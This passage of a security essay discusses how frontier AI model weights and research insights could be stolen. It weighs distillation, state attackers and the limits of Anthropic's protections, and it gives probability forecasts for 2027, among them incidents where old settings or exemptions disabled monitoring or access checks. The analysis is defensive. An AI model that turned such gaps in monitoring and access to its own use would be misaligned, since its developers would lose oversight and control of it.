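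These alternatives affect each other. Some of the open models' progress may come from distillation, so blocking it could widen the gap with frontier models and make their weights more worth stealing. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic makes the related point in the August report that thieves have more reason to go after its weights as it checks customers more strictly and makes its outputs harder to copy. Developers who make a model's outputs harder to copy therefore also need to protect its weights better.

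A rival may prefer to steal ideas rather than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) studies the techniques that make models better, which are scattered across code, documents and people's heads. Someone can reveal a technique in a short conversation or by leaving a screen visible. The habits of open research seem more dangerous for these techniques than for weights, because researchers are used to discussing methods with colleagues elsewhere. Two terabytes of weights can't be disclosed in conversation.

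For most criminals, free models and distillation are probably good enough that stealing frontier weights isn't worth the trouble. A state that wants an unreleased model, or wants to use a released one without being watched, has much more to gain, and Anthropic's current protections leave that kind of attacker out of scope.

### Forecasts

If this reading of the history is right, the following should happen. The probabilities are rough judgements.

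- Before the end of 2027, Anthropic or OpenAI will disclose another incident in which an old setting or an exemption switched off monitoring or an access check (85%). If both companies keep publishing as much as they do now and report nothing of the kind, the comparison with research tools is weaker than it looks.
- No outside assessor with access to internal systems will publicly rate either company at SL4 or higher before the end of 2027 (90%).
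- The last risk report that Anthropic publishes in 2027 will still say that its weight protections are not designed to stop states using new methods of attack (80%).
- The minimum standards due on 31 January 2027 will not require SL4 or an equivalent (90%).
- Before the end of 2027, a frontier developer or a government will confirm that someone copied the weights of a private frontier model without permission (15%). The low figure reflects how rarely such thefts become public as well as how rarely they may happen.
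- If there is a confirmed theft, the thief will have relied on a stolen credential, a misconfigured system or an insider, and not solely on previously unknown software flaws (75%).
- In that case, the company will also have first heard of the theft from someone outside it (65%). A company that catches the thief through its own monitoring, before the copy is complete, would be good evidence that frontier developers have escaped the pattern of the earlier cases.
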